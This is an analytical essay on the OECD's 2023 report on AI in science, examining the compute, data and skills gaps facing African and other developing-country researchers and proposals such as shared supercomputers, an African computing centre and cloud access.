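# The 2023 OECD report on AI in science: developing countries and access to computing power

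## What the report is and how it measures the gap

In June 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, a collection of 34 essays on how researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) and what governments could do to spread and improve that use. An executive summary and a long overview chapter precede the essays. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation that gathers statistics and compares policies for its member countries. Most of its 38 members are rich. A few, such as Colombia and Mexico, are middle-income, and none is in Africa.

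The book is mainly about the productivity of science, meaning how much new knowledge a given amount of research effort yields. In its overview chapter, the OECD gives three reasons to raise that productivity. Long-run economic growth depends on innovation, which draws on basic research. Much essential knowledge is still missing (nobody has established the cause of Alzheimer's disease, for example). And some economists argue that research is getting harder, so that each advance takes more people and money than the last. According to one essay, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. If AI could offset that trend, the benefit would be very large, and the OECD's executive summary describes it first of all as a benefit to OECD countries.

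Developing countries come last. The first four parts of the book deal with whether science is getting harder, with present uses of AI, with the near future and with public policy. The fifth part, on developing countries, has three essays, all centred on Africa:

- John Shawe-Taylor of University College London and Davor Orlič of the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, a British charity, write about small research grants that the foundation gave out in Africa.
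- Gregg Barrett writes about Cirrus, a planned computing centre in Johannesburg, and works for it.
- Peter Martey Addo, of the French Development Agency, writes about development aid.

Each essay recommends something that its author's own organisation runs, plans or pays for, so the recommendations are not independent assessments, though they may still be right.

Elsewhere in the book, staff of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, a US government supercomputing centre, propose that leading countries share computing resources with researchers who lack them. Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who helped build the AI research assistant Elicit, warn that language models come mostly from companies in English-speaking countries and have English- and Western-centred biases, which could favour researchers who are already well placed.

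### Whose views the book contains

The OECD committee responsible for the report is the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy (CSTP), set up in 1972 to improve co-operation on science, technology and innovation policy. Member governments and some non-member governments send delegates to it from their capitals. At its 122nd session, on 22–24 March 2023, the CSTP approved the executive summary and the overview chapter, but not the essays. Although CSTP delegates and the OECD's permanent staff had commented on the essays, the OECD (2023) asks readers in the book's legal notice not to report them as the views of the organisation or its members.

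The notice attributes the essays in "Parts I to IV" to their authors but omits Part V, on developing countries. Read literally, it leaves the status of that part's three essays open. The omission is most likely an oversight, perhaps left over from an earlier plan with four parts. The three essays carry their authors' names and affiliations, so it makes sense to treat them as personal opinion too.

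Governments approved the text of the overview, but much of it reports the opinions of individual essay authors, usually by name. In approving a sentence that begins "Barrett points out", governments approved a summary of Barrett's opinion. The executive summary mostly omits the names and gives the recommendations directly, so it is the closest thing in the book to a collective position of governments.

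### Compute, data and skills

Several essays attribute the gap between rich and poor countries to a shortage of *compute*, the processing power and hardware that researchers need to train or run AI models. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers. *Training* uses data to adjust those numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs improve, and this takes the most compute at one time. *Running* the model means using it after training, for instance to predict the shape of a protein or translate a sentence. A single use needs far less compute than training, though millions of uses add up. Most models train and run on *graphics processing units* (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at the same time.

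A researcher without enough GPUs on campus has two main options. The first is *high-performance computing* (HPC), which means supercomputers and large clusters of machines, usually run by national laboratories or universities that often award time by competition. The second is *cloud computing*, which means renting time on a company's machines over the internet. The OECD's summary calls state-of-the-art computing from commercial clouds "unrealistically expensive" for academics in most cases. The gap between those who can get large amounts of compute and those who cannot is called the *compute divide*.

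In *Artificial intelligence for science in Africa*, Barrett describes a compute gap in which African researchers depend on an ad hoc mix of campus computers and commercial clouds that is inadequate for the more powerful AI methods.

The data gap exists partly because some datasets have not been created and partly because others are not accessible. Addo notes in *Artificial intelligence, developing-country science and bilateral co‑operation* that most datasets on African languages are not openly available, so local developers often use unrepresentative data from developed countries instead.

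On the skills gap, Barrett writes that most of Africa lacks the engineers who prepare data and configure hardware, software and algorithms, and that supplying machines without these engineers would not be enough.

### The figure of 0.03%

The overview measures the gap with one set of figures, each region's share of AI conference papers in 2020. This is a reasonable measure because AI researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences. East Asia and the Pacific had 27%, North America 22%, Europe and Central Asia 19%, and sub-Saharan Africa 0.03%. Addo's essay includes the same four figures, and both texts cite the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, part of Stanford University's yearly statistical survey of the field.

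The African figure is wrong. The AI Index chart gives 0.3%, ten times as much. The other three figures match the chart after rounding (27.3%, 21.7% and 18.6%), so someone most likely typed an extra zero while copying. Sub-Saharan Africa's share is at least 0.3% in every chart of papers by region in that chapter, whether for journals, conferences or preprints. Both OECD texts also refer to "all conference publications", which a reader could take to mean conference papers on every subject, of which AI papers made up about a fifth.

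Even the correct figure needs an adjustment. The shares of the seven regions in the chart do not add up to 100%:

27.3 + 21.7 + 18.6 + 5.1 + 2.2 + 1.7 + 0.3 = 76.9

The rest are papers with no region assigned in the underlying database, Microsoft Academic Graph, in some cases because software had failed to read the authors' affiliations from the file. Among papers with a known region, sub-Saharan Africa's share was 0.3 ÷ 76.9, or about 0.4%. Because the 0.3% is rounded, the share could be anywhere from 0.33% to 0.46%. It would be higher if the software missed African affiliations more often than others, but there is no way to tell from these data.

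The latest comparable figure is from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which puts sub-Saharan Africa's share of the world's AI publications in 2024 at 0.83%. By then, the share of papers with no known region had grown to 37.3%. Excluding those papers, sub-Saharan Africa's share is about 1.3%.

| Region | AI Index: conference papers, 2020, % of all | % of those with a known region | Stanford HAI: all AI publications, 2024, % of all | % of those with a known region |
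|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | 27.3 | 35.5 | 26.4 | 42.2 |
| North America | 21.7 | 28.2 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 18.6 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 21.6 |
| South Asia | 5.1 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 13.2 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Unknown | 23.1 | – | 37.3 | – |

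The two figures don't show that Africa's share tripled in four years, because the surveys measure it differently. The 2024 figure comes from a different database, OpenAlex, and covers English-language computer science publications of every kind, including journal articles, books and preprints. The 2020 data also splits credit for joint work, so a paper with authors in Kenya, Germany and the United States counts as one-third of an African paper. The 2024 data gives each country on a paper a full count, which tends to help regions whose researchers often work with partners abroad.

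The AI Index warned that the 2020 conference data were incomplete, because papers from two well-known conferences were missing and others had lost the label of the conference where they appeared. Its definition of AI was also narrow and covered only a quarter of the papers at the 2020 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the main conferences in the field.

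An appendix to the same chapter repeats the count using the OECD's own broader definition, which includes machine-learning papers from other sciences, such as a biology paper that uses AI as a tool. By this definition, sub-Saharan Africa had 0.4% of conference papers and 1.0% of journal articles in 2020, or 1.5% of journal articles if papers of unknown region are excluded. The journal figure would have been more suitable for a book about AI in science, as distinct from research on AI. The 1.5% figure is also slightly above the 1.3% for 2024, which is another reason to doubt that the share has risen much. The region's peer-reviewed AI publications increased sevenfold between 2009 and 2019, according to the AI Index, but the rest of the world was also publishing more.

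The mistaken figure of 0.03% would mean that East Asia and the Pacific published about 900 times as many AI conference papers as sub-Saharan Africa. With 0.3% the ratio is about 90, and for journal articles under the OECD's definition it is 23. Even the smallest of these gaps is large for a region with roughly one in seven of the world's people. The mistake therefore exaggerates the OECD's point, but other evidence supports it. The mistake also makes African AI research look almost non-existent, and Barrett goes further, writing that AI-enabled scientific research "is not yet happening in Africa". The publication counts contradict this, as do the African projects and datasets that Shawe-Taylor and Orlič list in the same part of the book.

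The regional figures also don't divide simply into rich and poor countries. By Stanford HAI's count, India alone produced 7.6% of AI publications in 2024, slightly more than the United States (7.3%). The book's evidence on "developing countries" mostly concerns sub-Saharan Africa, so its conclusions may not apply to South Asia or Latin America. It is also impossible to tell from publication counts why a region publishes little, because a shortage of GPUs, usable data, trained engineers or research money in general would produce the same low number.

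### From "a case" to "a strong case"

The recommendation on funding also changed between the essays and the summary. Shawe-Taylor and Orlič end their essay cautiously, writing that "on first impression" there is "a case" for giving sub-Saharan Africa far more money than K4A had. K4A, their own foundation, had a budget of 500,000 Canadian dollars over three years for the activities they describe. Their claim is modest, since almost any serious research programme for a whole subcontinent would cost more than that.

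The overview keeps the phrases "on first impression" and "a case" and attributes both to Shawe-Taylor and Orlič. But it omits the comparison with K4A, so it calls for much greater funding for AI in science without saying what the funding should be greater than. The executive summary also omits "on first impression" and the authors' names. It refers to "a strong case" and extends it to "possibly other developing regions". The same paragraph describes low-cost models of support as "proven", whereas Shawe-Taylor and Orlič wrote that small-scale initiatives "can be effective".

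Summaries usually lose qualifications, and the delegates may have had other grounds for the stronger wording, but the book does not give any. The firmest version of the claim, which governments approved, therefore has less argument behind it than the tentative version in the essay. The OECD was much more careful about the underlying problem. According to the overview, it is "unclear thus far" whether AI will widen the scientific gap between rich and poor countries, and *Accelerating science could be the most valuable use of AI*, an OECD blog post about the book, still describes the consequences for science in the developing world as unclear.

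## Whether a few firms and countries hold too much of AI research

AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries if research settled on methods that only a few rich organisations can afford. In *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay in the OECD's book, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Joel Klinger ask whether the influence of large technology companies has made the field too focused on *deep learning*. This method, used in most of today's best-known AI systems, trains models made of many layers of simple calculating units. It works best with a great deal of data and compute, and large technology companies have both. The essay is mainly about firms and universities, but part of its argument applies directly to poorer countries.

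### The case for variety

The essay gives three reasons to keep pursuing several approaches to AI. One is creativity. New technologies often combine older ones, so researchers who abandon older techniques have less to combine. In 2016, for example, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by combining deep learning with tree search, an older technique that works through possible sequences of moves.

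Concentration could also make AI research less inclusive. Advertising companies have huge amounts of user data for training, while schools have much less. Doctors may need to know why a system recommended a treatment, but the calculations inside a deep-learning model are hard to inspect. If research follows the needs of advertisers, schools and hospitals may never get AI that suits them. The same reasoning applies to speakers of African languages with little available data.

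The last reason is resilience. Depending on a single design is risky because it may turn out to have a serious fault, as the combustion engine did once its effect on the climate became clear. Mateos-Garcia and Klinger say that deep learning performs poorly on unfamiliar data, is vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, uses a lot of energy, and picks up biases from datasets too large to filter carefully.

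They then describe two processes that could narrow research anyway. The first is *economies of scale and scope*, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it or make things that go with it. Companies developed GPUs for computer-game graphics, and the chips happened to suit deep learning. Once deep learning worked well, companies invested in more chips, software and data for it, which improved it further. A rival method that needed different hardware would get none of this help, even if it were as good.

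The second process is a *collective choice problem*, in which decisions that make sense for each research team are bad for the field as a whole. A team that spends years on a neglected method bears the full loss if it fails but shares the benefit with everyone if it succeeds, so it is safer to make a slight improvement to the leading method and publish soon. If every team reasons this way, nobody maintains the alternatives. Races between companies and between countries add to the pressure for quick results, and companies have another reason to prefer deep learning, which uses data and machines they already own.

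### Evidence from 1.8 million articles

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of narrowing in 1.84 million articles on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They identified about 100,000 articles on AI and used software to find groups of words that tend to occur together in the abstracts, such as "clinical, patients, medical". They treated each group as a topic and, after discarding generic groups, had more than 550 topics.

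They measured diversity in three ways. One measure, the Rao–Stirling index, depends on how evenly the research divides among topics and on how different the topics are:

D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of research on topics i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two topics, which is larger if they rarely appear in the same article. The sum covers every pair of topics. In a field with two topics at a distance of 1 and half the research on each, D is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If one topic grows to 90%, D falls to 0.09. If the split is even but the topics are closely related, with a distance of 0.2, D is 0.05.

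By this index, and by a simpler measure of evenness alone, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stalled from 2017. The third measure, which adds up the distances between topics regardless of how much research each attracts, mostly levelled off earlier. The OECD essay dates the stall to the mid-2010s and says that diversity had started to decline, whereas Klinger and colleagues write only that it had "perhaps" started to. The general pattern of growth followed by a stall held in several checks, including one that used the same number of articles from each year.

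A stall in diversity does not mean that researchers were exploring fewer ideas. The first two measures use shares, and the field was growing so fast that 60% of the AI articles appeared after 2018. If the number of articles on a topic doubles while the field triples, the topic's share falls by a third even though more people are working on it.

According to the OECD essay, 20% of AI papers in 2020 had at least one company author, and companies were ten times as likely to take part in AI research as in other research on arXiv. But their share of AI research was not rising. The 15 most active companies contributed to about 25% of AI papers between 2015 and 2019 and almost 20% in early 2020, because other organisations' output was growing faster. Company papers dealt more often than other papers with advertising, product recommendations and GPU software, and less often with medicine, epidemics,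 law and ethics.

In samples of equal size, company papers were less diverse than other papers by every measure. The evidence from comparing individual organisations is weaker than the essay suggests. Klinger and colleagues made 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations, adjusting for how much each published. Company research was less diverse in 15 of them, but only five were statistically significant at the 5% level.

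The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide. These four universities were also among the most frequent partners of companies. The more important division may therefore be the one that separates a few rich universities and companies from everyone else. Papers with company authors received about twice as many citations as others, even after adjusting for topic, so their influence probably reached well beyond the companies' staff.

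Mateos-Garcia and Klinger themselves raise the main objection, that concentration may be efficient. If deep learning is the best approach, researchers who switch to it avoid wasting effort on dead ends. Some of the earlier variety may also have come from habit or a lack of equipment. Their data cannot settle this because they cover what people published and do not measure what the field gained or lost. The data also do not show that companies caused the narrowing, since companies may have chosen topics that were about to grow anyway.

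The report relies on an investor's argument that it is unwise to put everything into one approach when nobody knows which will succeed. That is reasonable, but it does not show how much a government should spend on the alternatives, or which ones it should fund. Klinger and colleagues point out that the people who know most about a neglected idea are usually the ones asking for money to study it.

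### Deep learning in 2026

The argument from deep learning's technical limits is weaker now than in 2023. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's deep-learning system, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). A system that could handle only problems close to its training data could hardly have helped solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years, so the field's heavy investment in deep learning now looks much less like a mistake.

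The proof also gives some support to the argument from creativity. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step by fixed logical rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Such logical methods belong to an older tradition in AI, whose share of research was falling in Klinger and colleagues' data. As with AlphaGo, the success came from combining old and new techniques.

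The AI-assisted proof does not weaken the argument from inclusiveness. A mathematician can rely on a checked proof without understanding the model that helped to find it, but a doctor has no such check on a treatment that a model recommends. The proof also doesn't help a school that has little data. Because it came from a company laboratory, it adds to the concern about who controls the leading systems.

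One sign of that control is how many new researchers take jobs in industry. According to the OECD's overview chapter, 21% of new US PhDs in AI went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. The trend has since partly reversed. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, a blog post about Stanford's AI Index, reports that industry's share in the United States and Canada fell from 77% in 2022 to 62.75% in 2024.

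Stanford HAI describes the share as flat over those two years, which does not fit these figures. But it also reports that the total number of new AI PhDs rose by 22%, so the number entering industry, rather than the share, probably stayed flat. For every 100 new PhDs in 2022, 77 went into industry. By 2024 there were 122 new PhDs for every 100 in 2022, and 62.75% of 122 is again about 77, so all of the growth went to academia.

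There has been no such reversal in who builds the leading models. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which companies produced 87 (91.6%) and universities one. Most of the others were collaborations between the two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42. By country, the United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation rates. The list therefore reflects who builds the best-known systems much more than who does AI research in general, since companies took part in only about a fifth of AI papers in 2020.

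University researchers rarely have the equipment to compete. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that researchers without industrial-scale compute can study smaller models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about the largest ones. Marciniak accepts that large firms make advanced tools widely available, and sees the danger in dependence on these firms rather than in their size itself. Researchers in poor countries are likely to benefit from the tools and also depend on the firms, though open-weight models, which anyone can download, reduce that dependence.

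### Counting cloud computing by country

The publication shares by region show where researchers work, but not where the computers are. Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to locate them in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, an OECD working paper. Cloud companies let customers choose among *regions*, each a group of connected data centres near a particular city. The researchers list each company's regions from its public website, record which types of GPU customers can rent in each, and add up the results by country. They class regions with recent, powerful GPUs as able to support training models, and those with only older GPUs as suitable for running them.

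The OECD tried the method in 2023 on six providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. *The geography of AI compute* reports that the pilot found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, 101 of them in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD countries had public cloud compute that could support training, and four more had only enough to run models. The other 21 members had no public cloud compute for AI, so the divide also exists among rich countries.

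Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, give the figures for each country, which make it possible to compare OECD members with the rest:

| Most advanced public cloud compute in 2023 | OECD members | Other economies |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs suitable for training | 13 | 4 |
| GPUs suitable only for running models | 4 | 9 |
| Cloud regions but no GPUs | 5 | 4 |
| Total with a cloud region | 22 | 17 |

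The four non-members in the top row are China, Hong Kong, India and Singapore. China and the United States together had 49 of the world's 101 regions with GPUs. (This total matches the OECD's 101 regions of all kinds only by coincidence.) South Africa was the only African country with any cloud regions. It had three, one of which had GPUs of a type dating from 2017.

The method shows which chips customers can rent in a region but not how many there are, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that cloud companies treat those numbers as highly confidential. It also omits companies' private clusters, government and university supercomputers, and smaller cloud providers. The pilot did not include Google's own AI chips either. OECD researchers have since automated the method, divided regions into smaller zones and added more types of chip, but they still cannot count the chips.

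The results also depend on which providers are counted. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a later Oxford count added three European companies and found 27 regions with AI chips in the European Union, compared with 11 in the pilot. Some of that increase must come from the added companies. South Africa was still the only African country in the later count, but the count would miss any African provider not on its list, just as the pilot missed the European ones in 2023.

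Most importantly, the method measures where machines are located rather than who can use them. A researcher in Nairobi can rent GPUs in the Netherlands. Location affects which government can regulate the machines, where the jobs are and how quickly a system responds. But price usually matters more to someone training a research model, and the counts do not include prices.

### The example of weather forecasting

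Weather forecasting, which every country needs, is one example of this concentration. Traditional forecasts use supercomputers to solve the equations of the atmosphere. AI models instead learn from decades of past weather, and once trained they need far less computing for each forecast. In *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) find that collaborations between public forecasting centres and a few multinational technology companies produce almost all of the leading models. They also list a selection of 22 supercomputing centres for weather and climate, including two in India but none in Africa or South America.

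They also list the compute behind several models. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours of training gives a rough idea of scale, although the chips differ in speed:

| Model | Developer | Training | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts | 1 week on 64 A100 GPUs | 10,800 |
| Aurora | Microsoft | 2.5 weeks on 32 A100 GPUs | 13,400 |
| GraphCast | Google | 4 weeks on 32 Google chips | 21,500 |
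| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | 16 days on 192 V100 GPUs (for each of several models) | 73,700 |
| FourCastNet 3 | Nvidia and partners | 78 hours on 1,024 H100 GPUs, then 23 hours on fewer | 89,600 |

Training Aurora on the four GPUs a typical academic has would take at least 20 weeks, not counting failed attempts. That is a serious obstacle, but a modest shared machine would remove it. Pangu-Weather also shows a weakness in the OECD's categories, because Huawei trained it on V100s, the 2017 chips that the pilot classed as suitable only for running models. A country with enough older GPUs may therefore be able to train useful scientific models, even if it has no newer ones. South Africa's one cloud region with GPUs had V100s, but nobody outside the cloud company knows how many.

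Mozaffari and colleagues disagree with commentators who say that AI is democratising weather forecasting because the finished models are cheap to run. One reason is that users have little say in what the models are for. The benefits are also uneven. Researchers found that AIFS, an AI model, produced better forecasts overall than the European centre's conventional model, but that the improvement was greatest in wealthier and more densely populated regions. Poorer regions were already behind. An earlier study that Mozaffari and colleagues cite found that a seven-day temperature forecast in a rich country is more accurate than a one-day forecast in a low-income country.

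Much of the problem comes from the data. Most of the models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with earlier forecasts. Where weather stations are scarce, ERA5 relies more on the forecasts, and the AI models learn their errors. Training reduces the average error across the world, which favours places with good data. The usual tests also rely on ERA5, so they can miss the same errors. Extra GPUs would let African researchers train models for their own region, but would not supply the missing observations. Mozaffari and colleagues therefore want more investment in weather stations and other observing equipment, which takes longer to build than computing power but may improve forecasts more.

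## Shared supercomputers, an African computing centre or rented time

A few dozen GPUs could train a weather model like Aurora in a few weeks, but hardly any African university is known to have that many. The OECD's book discusses three ways to supply them. Rich countries could share their supercomputers, an African computing centre could own its machines, or researchers could use free or rented time on commercial clouds.

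### What African researchers have now

Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Train*, used public records to map Africa's research computers. They cite a count of up to 35 supercomputers in 11 countries, but most of that capacity consists of ordinary processors, which suit traditional simulations better than AI. They describe GPUs in five national or university systems:

| Country | GPUs | Chip design dates from |
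|---|---|---|
| Morocco (Toubkal) | about 20 A100s and 12 H100s | 2020 and 2022 |
| Senegal (Taouey) | 48 V100s | 2017 |
| South Africa (Lengau) | 36 V100s | 2017 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 24 K80s | 2012 |
| Tunisia | 8 A100s | 2020 |

The list includes about 150 GPUs, more than two-thirds of which are V100s or older. Some of the software that makes large language models efficient doesn't run on chips that old. Manouan and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete. It omits the University of Cape Town's cluster, for example, which also has GPUs but may be too small or too poorly documented to be included.

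They also compare these systems with a single Nvidia server from 2024, whose eight GPUs are together rated at 72 to 144 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Lengau is rated at about 1 petaflop. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Nvidia's figure is for the low-precision calculations that AI uses, while supercomputer ratings are normally for high-precision ones, which are slower.

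The widely repeated figure that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the compute it needs comes from a 2024 article by the UN Development Programme and two partners. It is based on up to 11,000 members of Zindi, a website that runs data-science competitions. The other 95% relied on Colab, Google's cloud service. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, apply the 5% to Africa's "AI research community". They add that African researchers need six days for each round of an experiment that takes 30 minutes in the G7 countries.

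But people who enter competitions are not a representative sample of researchers, and some may use Colab because it is good enough for the task. Shortages are also common elsewhere. Only 10% of scientists in a survey that Channing and Ghosh cite had state-of-the-art hardware. The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much worse off African researchers are, though the short list of machines also suggests that they are worse off.

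### Time on rich countries' supercomputers

Georgia Tourassi, Mallikarjun Shankar and Feiyi Wang argue for shared supercomputers in *High-performance computing leadership to enable advances in artificial intelligence*, an essay in the OECD's book. They work at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility in Tennessee, whose Summit and Frontier machines each ranked as the world's fastest when new.

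Researchers apply for computing time at Oak Ridge through two competitive programmes, and outside experts review their proposals. Applicants request three to five times as much time as the centre has. A successful project typically gets about 100 times as much as a university, laboratory or company routinely has. According to the OECD's overview, researchers in developing countries can also win time.

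The main attraction of sharing supercomputers is that the machines already exist and experienced staff keep them running, so a good project in a poor country could use equipment that its own government could not afford. But competitive review tends to favour applicants who can show that their software already works on a large machine, which a researcher who has never used a cluster cannot do.

Tourassi and colleagues propose training to deal with this. Beginners would follow tutorials on a laptop or a small cloud account, move on to a larger cloud account or their institution's cluster, and finally apply for time on a national supercomputer. The plan is sensible, but most African universities lack the middle step, so somebody would have to provide medium-sized machines as well as tutorials.

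The essay also proposes that leading countries, including the United States and members of the European Union, put computing resources into a shared pool for "deserving entities". The pool would be modelled on the computing grants that cloud companies already give universities, which governments could extend "potentially across all OECD countries". Limiting it to OECD countries would leave out every African country and most other poor ones. Tourassi and colleagues did not mean to exclude them, since they write elsewhere that national laboratories could support "partner countries" with few resources. But they do not explain how a country would become a partner. The OECD's overview lists matters that the pool's members would need to settle, such as how much each contributes and how to handle sensitive data.

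In another of the book's essays, the British physicist and computer scientist Tony Hey asks whether academics can still compete with technology companies. He also recommends a shared resource: public research programmes with a cloud that gives scientists the compute they need for AI. This proposal addresses the gap between universities and companies, and would help poor countries only if the cloud were open to them.

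The overview names two schemes as possible models, and both have since gone ahead. One is the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR connected about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states with computing and other AI resources in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run a permanent version. The money pays for co-ordination, training and a website where researchers can find resources, while government, university and company partners supply the machines.

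The NAIRR Pilot accepts only US-based researchers at US-based institutions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It also expects them to have other funding for the research itself. A scientist in Nairobi therefore cannot apply, and many scientists there would not meet the funding condition even if the location rule changed.

In the other scheme, the European Union and Japan agreed to give their scientists access to each other's supercomputers. The agreement led to HANAMI, a three-year project that started in 2024 with 14 European and 10 Japanese research organisations and up to €5 million of EU money, as the news service Science|Business reported in *EU and Japan agree to share supercomputers in groundbreaking deal* (2023). HANAMI mainly aims to test and improve existing scientific software on different kinds of machine.

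Even among rich partners, access took time to arrange. At first, European members could use Japan's Fugaku supercomputer only if their institution had its own agreement with RIKEN R-CCS, the centre that runs it. In June 2025 the centre signed a letter of intent with its European counterpart to give more of them access (RIKEN R-CCS, 2025). In December 2025 the two sides were still discussing how to make shared access last, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *HANAMI Highlights EU–Japan HPC Cooperation* (2025). The EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026), issued in May 2026, mentioned supercomputers only in connection with a quantum-computing project and did not mention computing access for poor countries.

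HANAMI is an exchange, since each side has large machines that the other wants to use. A poor country without a supercomputer has nothing comparable to offer, so its access to a shared pool would be a form of aid and would depend on the donors' budgets and foreign policy.

Sharing computers within a country does not automatically reach weaker institutions either. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at universities in the top US category for research activity made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and received roughly three-quarters of the time. These universities also employ a large share of the country's researchers, so the figures do not prove that the allocation was unfair. By these figures, the average user there received only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere. Most of the difference therefore comes from who becomes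 a user, which supports the emphasis on training.

Poor countries could also share supercomputers with one another. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers jointly for 36 countries, has a budget of about €8 billion for 2021–2027. Manouan and colleagues suggest an African equivalent, which they estimate would cost about $10 billion, or 17% of a planned African AI fund. The participating governments would first have to agree on where to put the machines and how to divide the computing time.

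### An African centre with its own machines

Barrett argues for computing facilities owned within Africa. Cirrus, which he heads, grew out of a scientific collaboration in 2017 at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. It plans to provide computing, data and engineers free of charge to universities and research institutes across the continent, which would take part through the AI Africa Consortium. Computing time would be allocated through peer review, rules on fair distribution and a lottery, which would give newcomers a chance that peer review alone might deny them.

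Between 15 and 25 multinational companies would own Cirrus and pay $7 million to $20 million each, for a total of between $105 million (15 × $7 million) and $500 million (25 × $20 million). The plan includes a building, computers and staff, as well as a business incubator and an investment fund with a target of $35 million.

Barrett expects private ownership to protect the centre from political interference and from South African rules on who owns the results of publicly funded research. Private ownership could also push research towards the owners' commercial interests, a problem that Mateos-Garcia and Klinger describe in AI research generally. Barrett answers that many owners would have many different interests. That would help if they came from different industries, but 20 companies that all wanted better advertising would still produce narrow research.

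When Barrett wrote the essay, Cirrus had yet to find the partners its plan depended on, and the next step was to appoint an investment bank to look for them. Slides that Cirrus presented in 2022 for the *African Regional Workshop on SciTinyML* describe the project as "funded out of the pockets of those involved". Some smaller activities had begun, including courses and free kits for machine learning on tiny devices, but these do not need a supercomputer. The essay shows that people at Wits had worked out a detailed design, but not that companies were willing to pay for it.

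The University of Cape Town is planning a more modest, publicly funded project. According to the university's March announcement, *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026), its African Compute Initiative will build the largest GPU cluster for AI research at any African higher education institution. The British and Canadian governments are funding it through AI for Development, a £58 million programme that also covers many other activities. The announcement doesn't give the cluster's budget or number of GPUs.

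The university aims to have the cluster running within 12 months, with about 100 active users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the end of the third year. Three hundred users is a small number for a continent, but this goal is much easier to achieve than the plans for Cirrus. The cluster will go into an existing data centre and use the same software as ilifu, a research cloud that has served more than 1,000 astronomers and biologists since 2015. Researchers with unreliable internet connections will be able to submit a job, disconnect and collect the results later.

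The design was still undecided in mid-2026. *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* (Thwani, 2026) describes a May meeting where researchers and funders discussed what to build and who should use it. Rob Simmonds, who helps run ilifu, warned that a cluster loses value fastest in its first 18 months, so getting it working quickly and reliably is more important than maximum performance. A long delay after the hardware arrives would waste much of the money.

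Georgina Rakotonirainy, a statistician at the university, pointed out that different ideas of fairness can conflict. If 80 of a cluster's 100 users work at one university and the other 20 at four others, equal time for each user would give the largest university 80% of the total, while equal time for each institution would give it 20%.

### Free and rented cloud time

With cloud computing, researchers don't have to wait for a building and a power supply, and they can use a recent GPU for an afternoon without buying it. Free allowances let people with no equipment get started. But Tourassi and colleagues note that Google does not guarantee Colab users a GPU, and that even paying customers might get an older chip and be limited to runs of 24 hours. Researchers can save their work and restart, but this is impractical for a model that needs weeks on dozens of chips.

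Paid Colab subscriptions now include A100 chips, according to Manouan and colleagues, so the complaint about old chips is partly out of date. Free users still get much older chips for a few hours a week. For more computing power, many African developers depend on donations. A Senegalese group built a speech model for the Wolof language with computing power donated by a local start-up. Such a donation can make one project possible, but the group cannot plan years of research around it.

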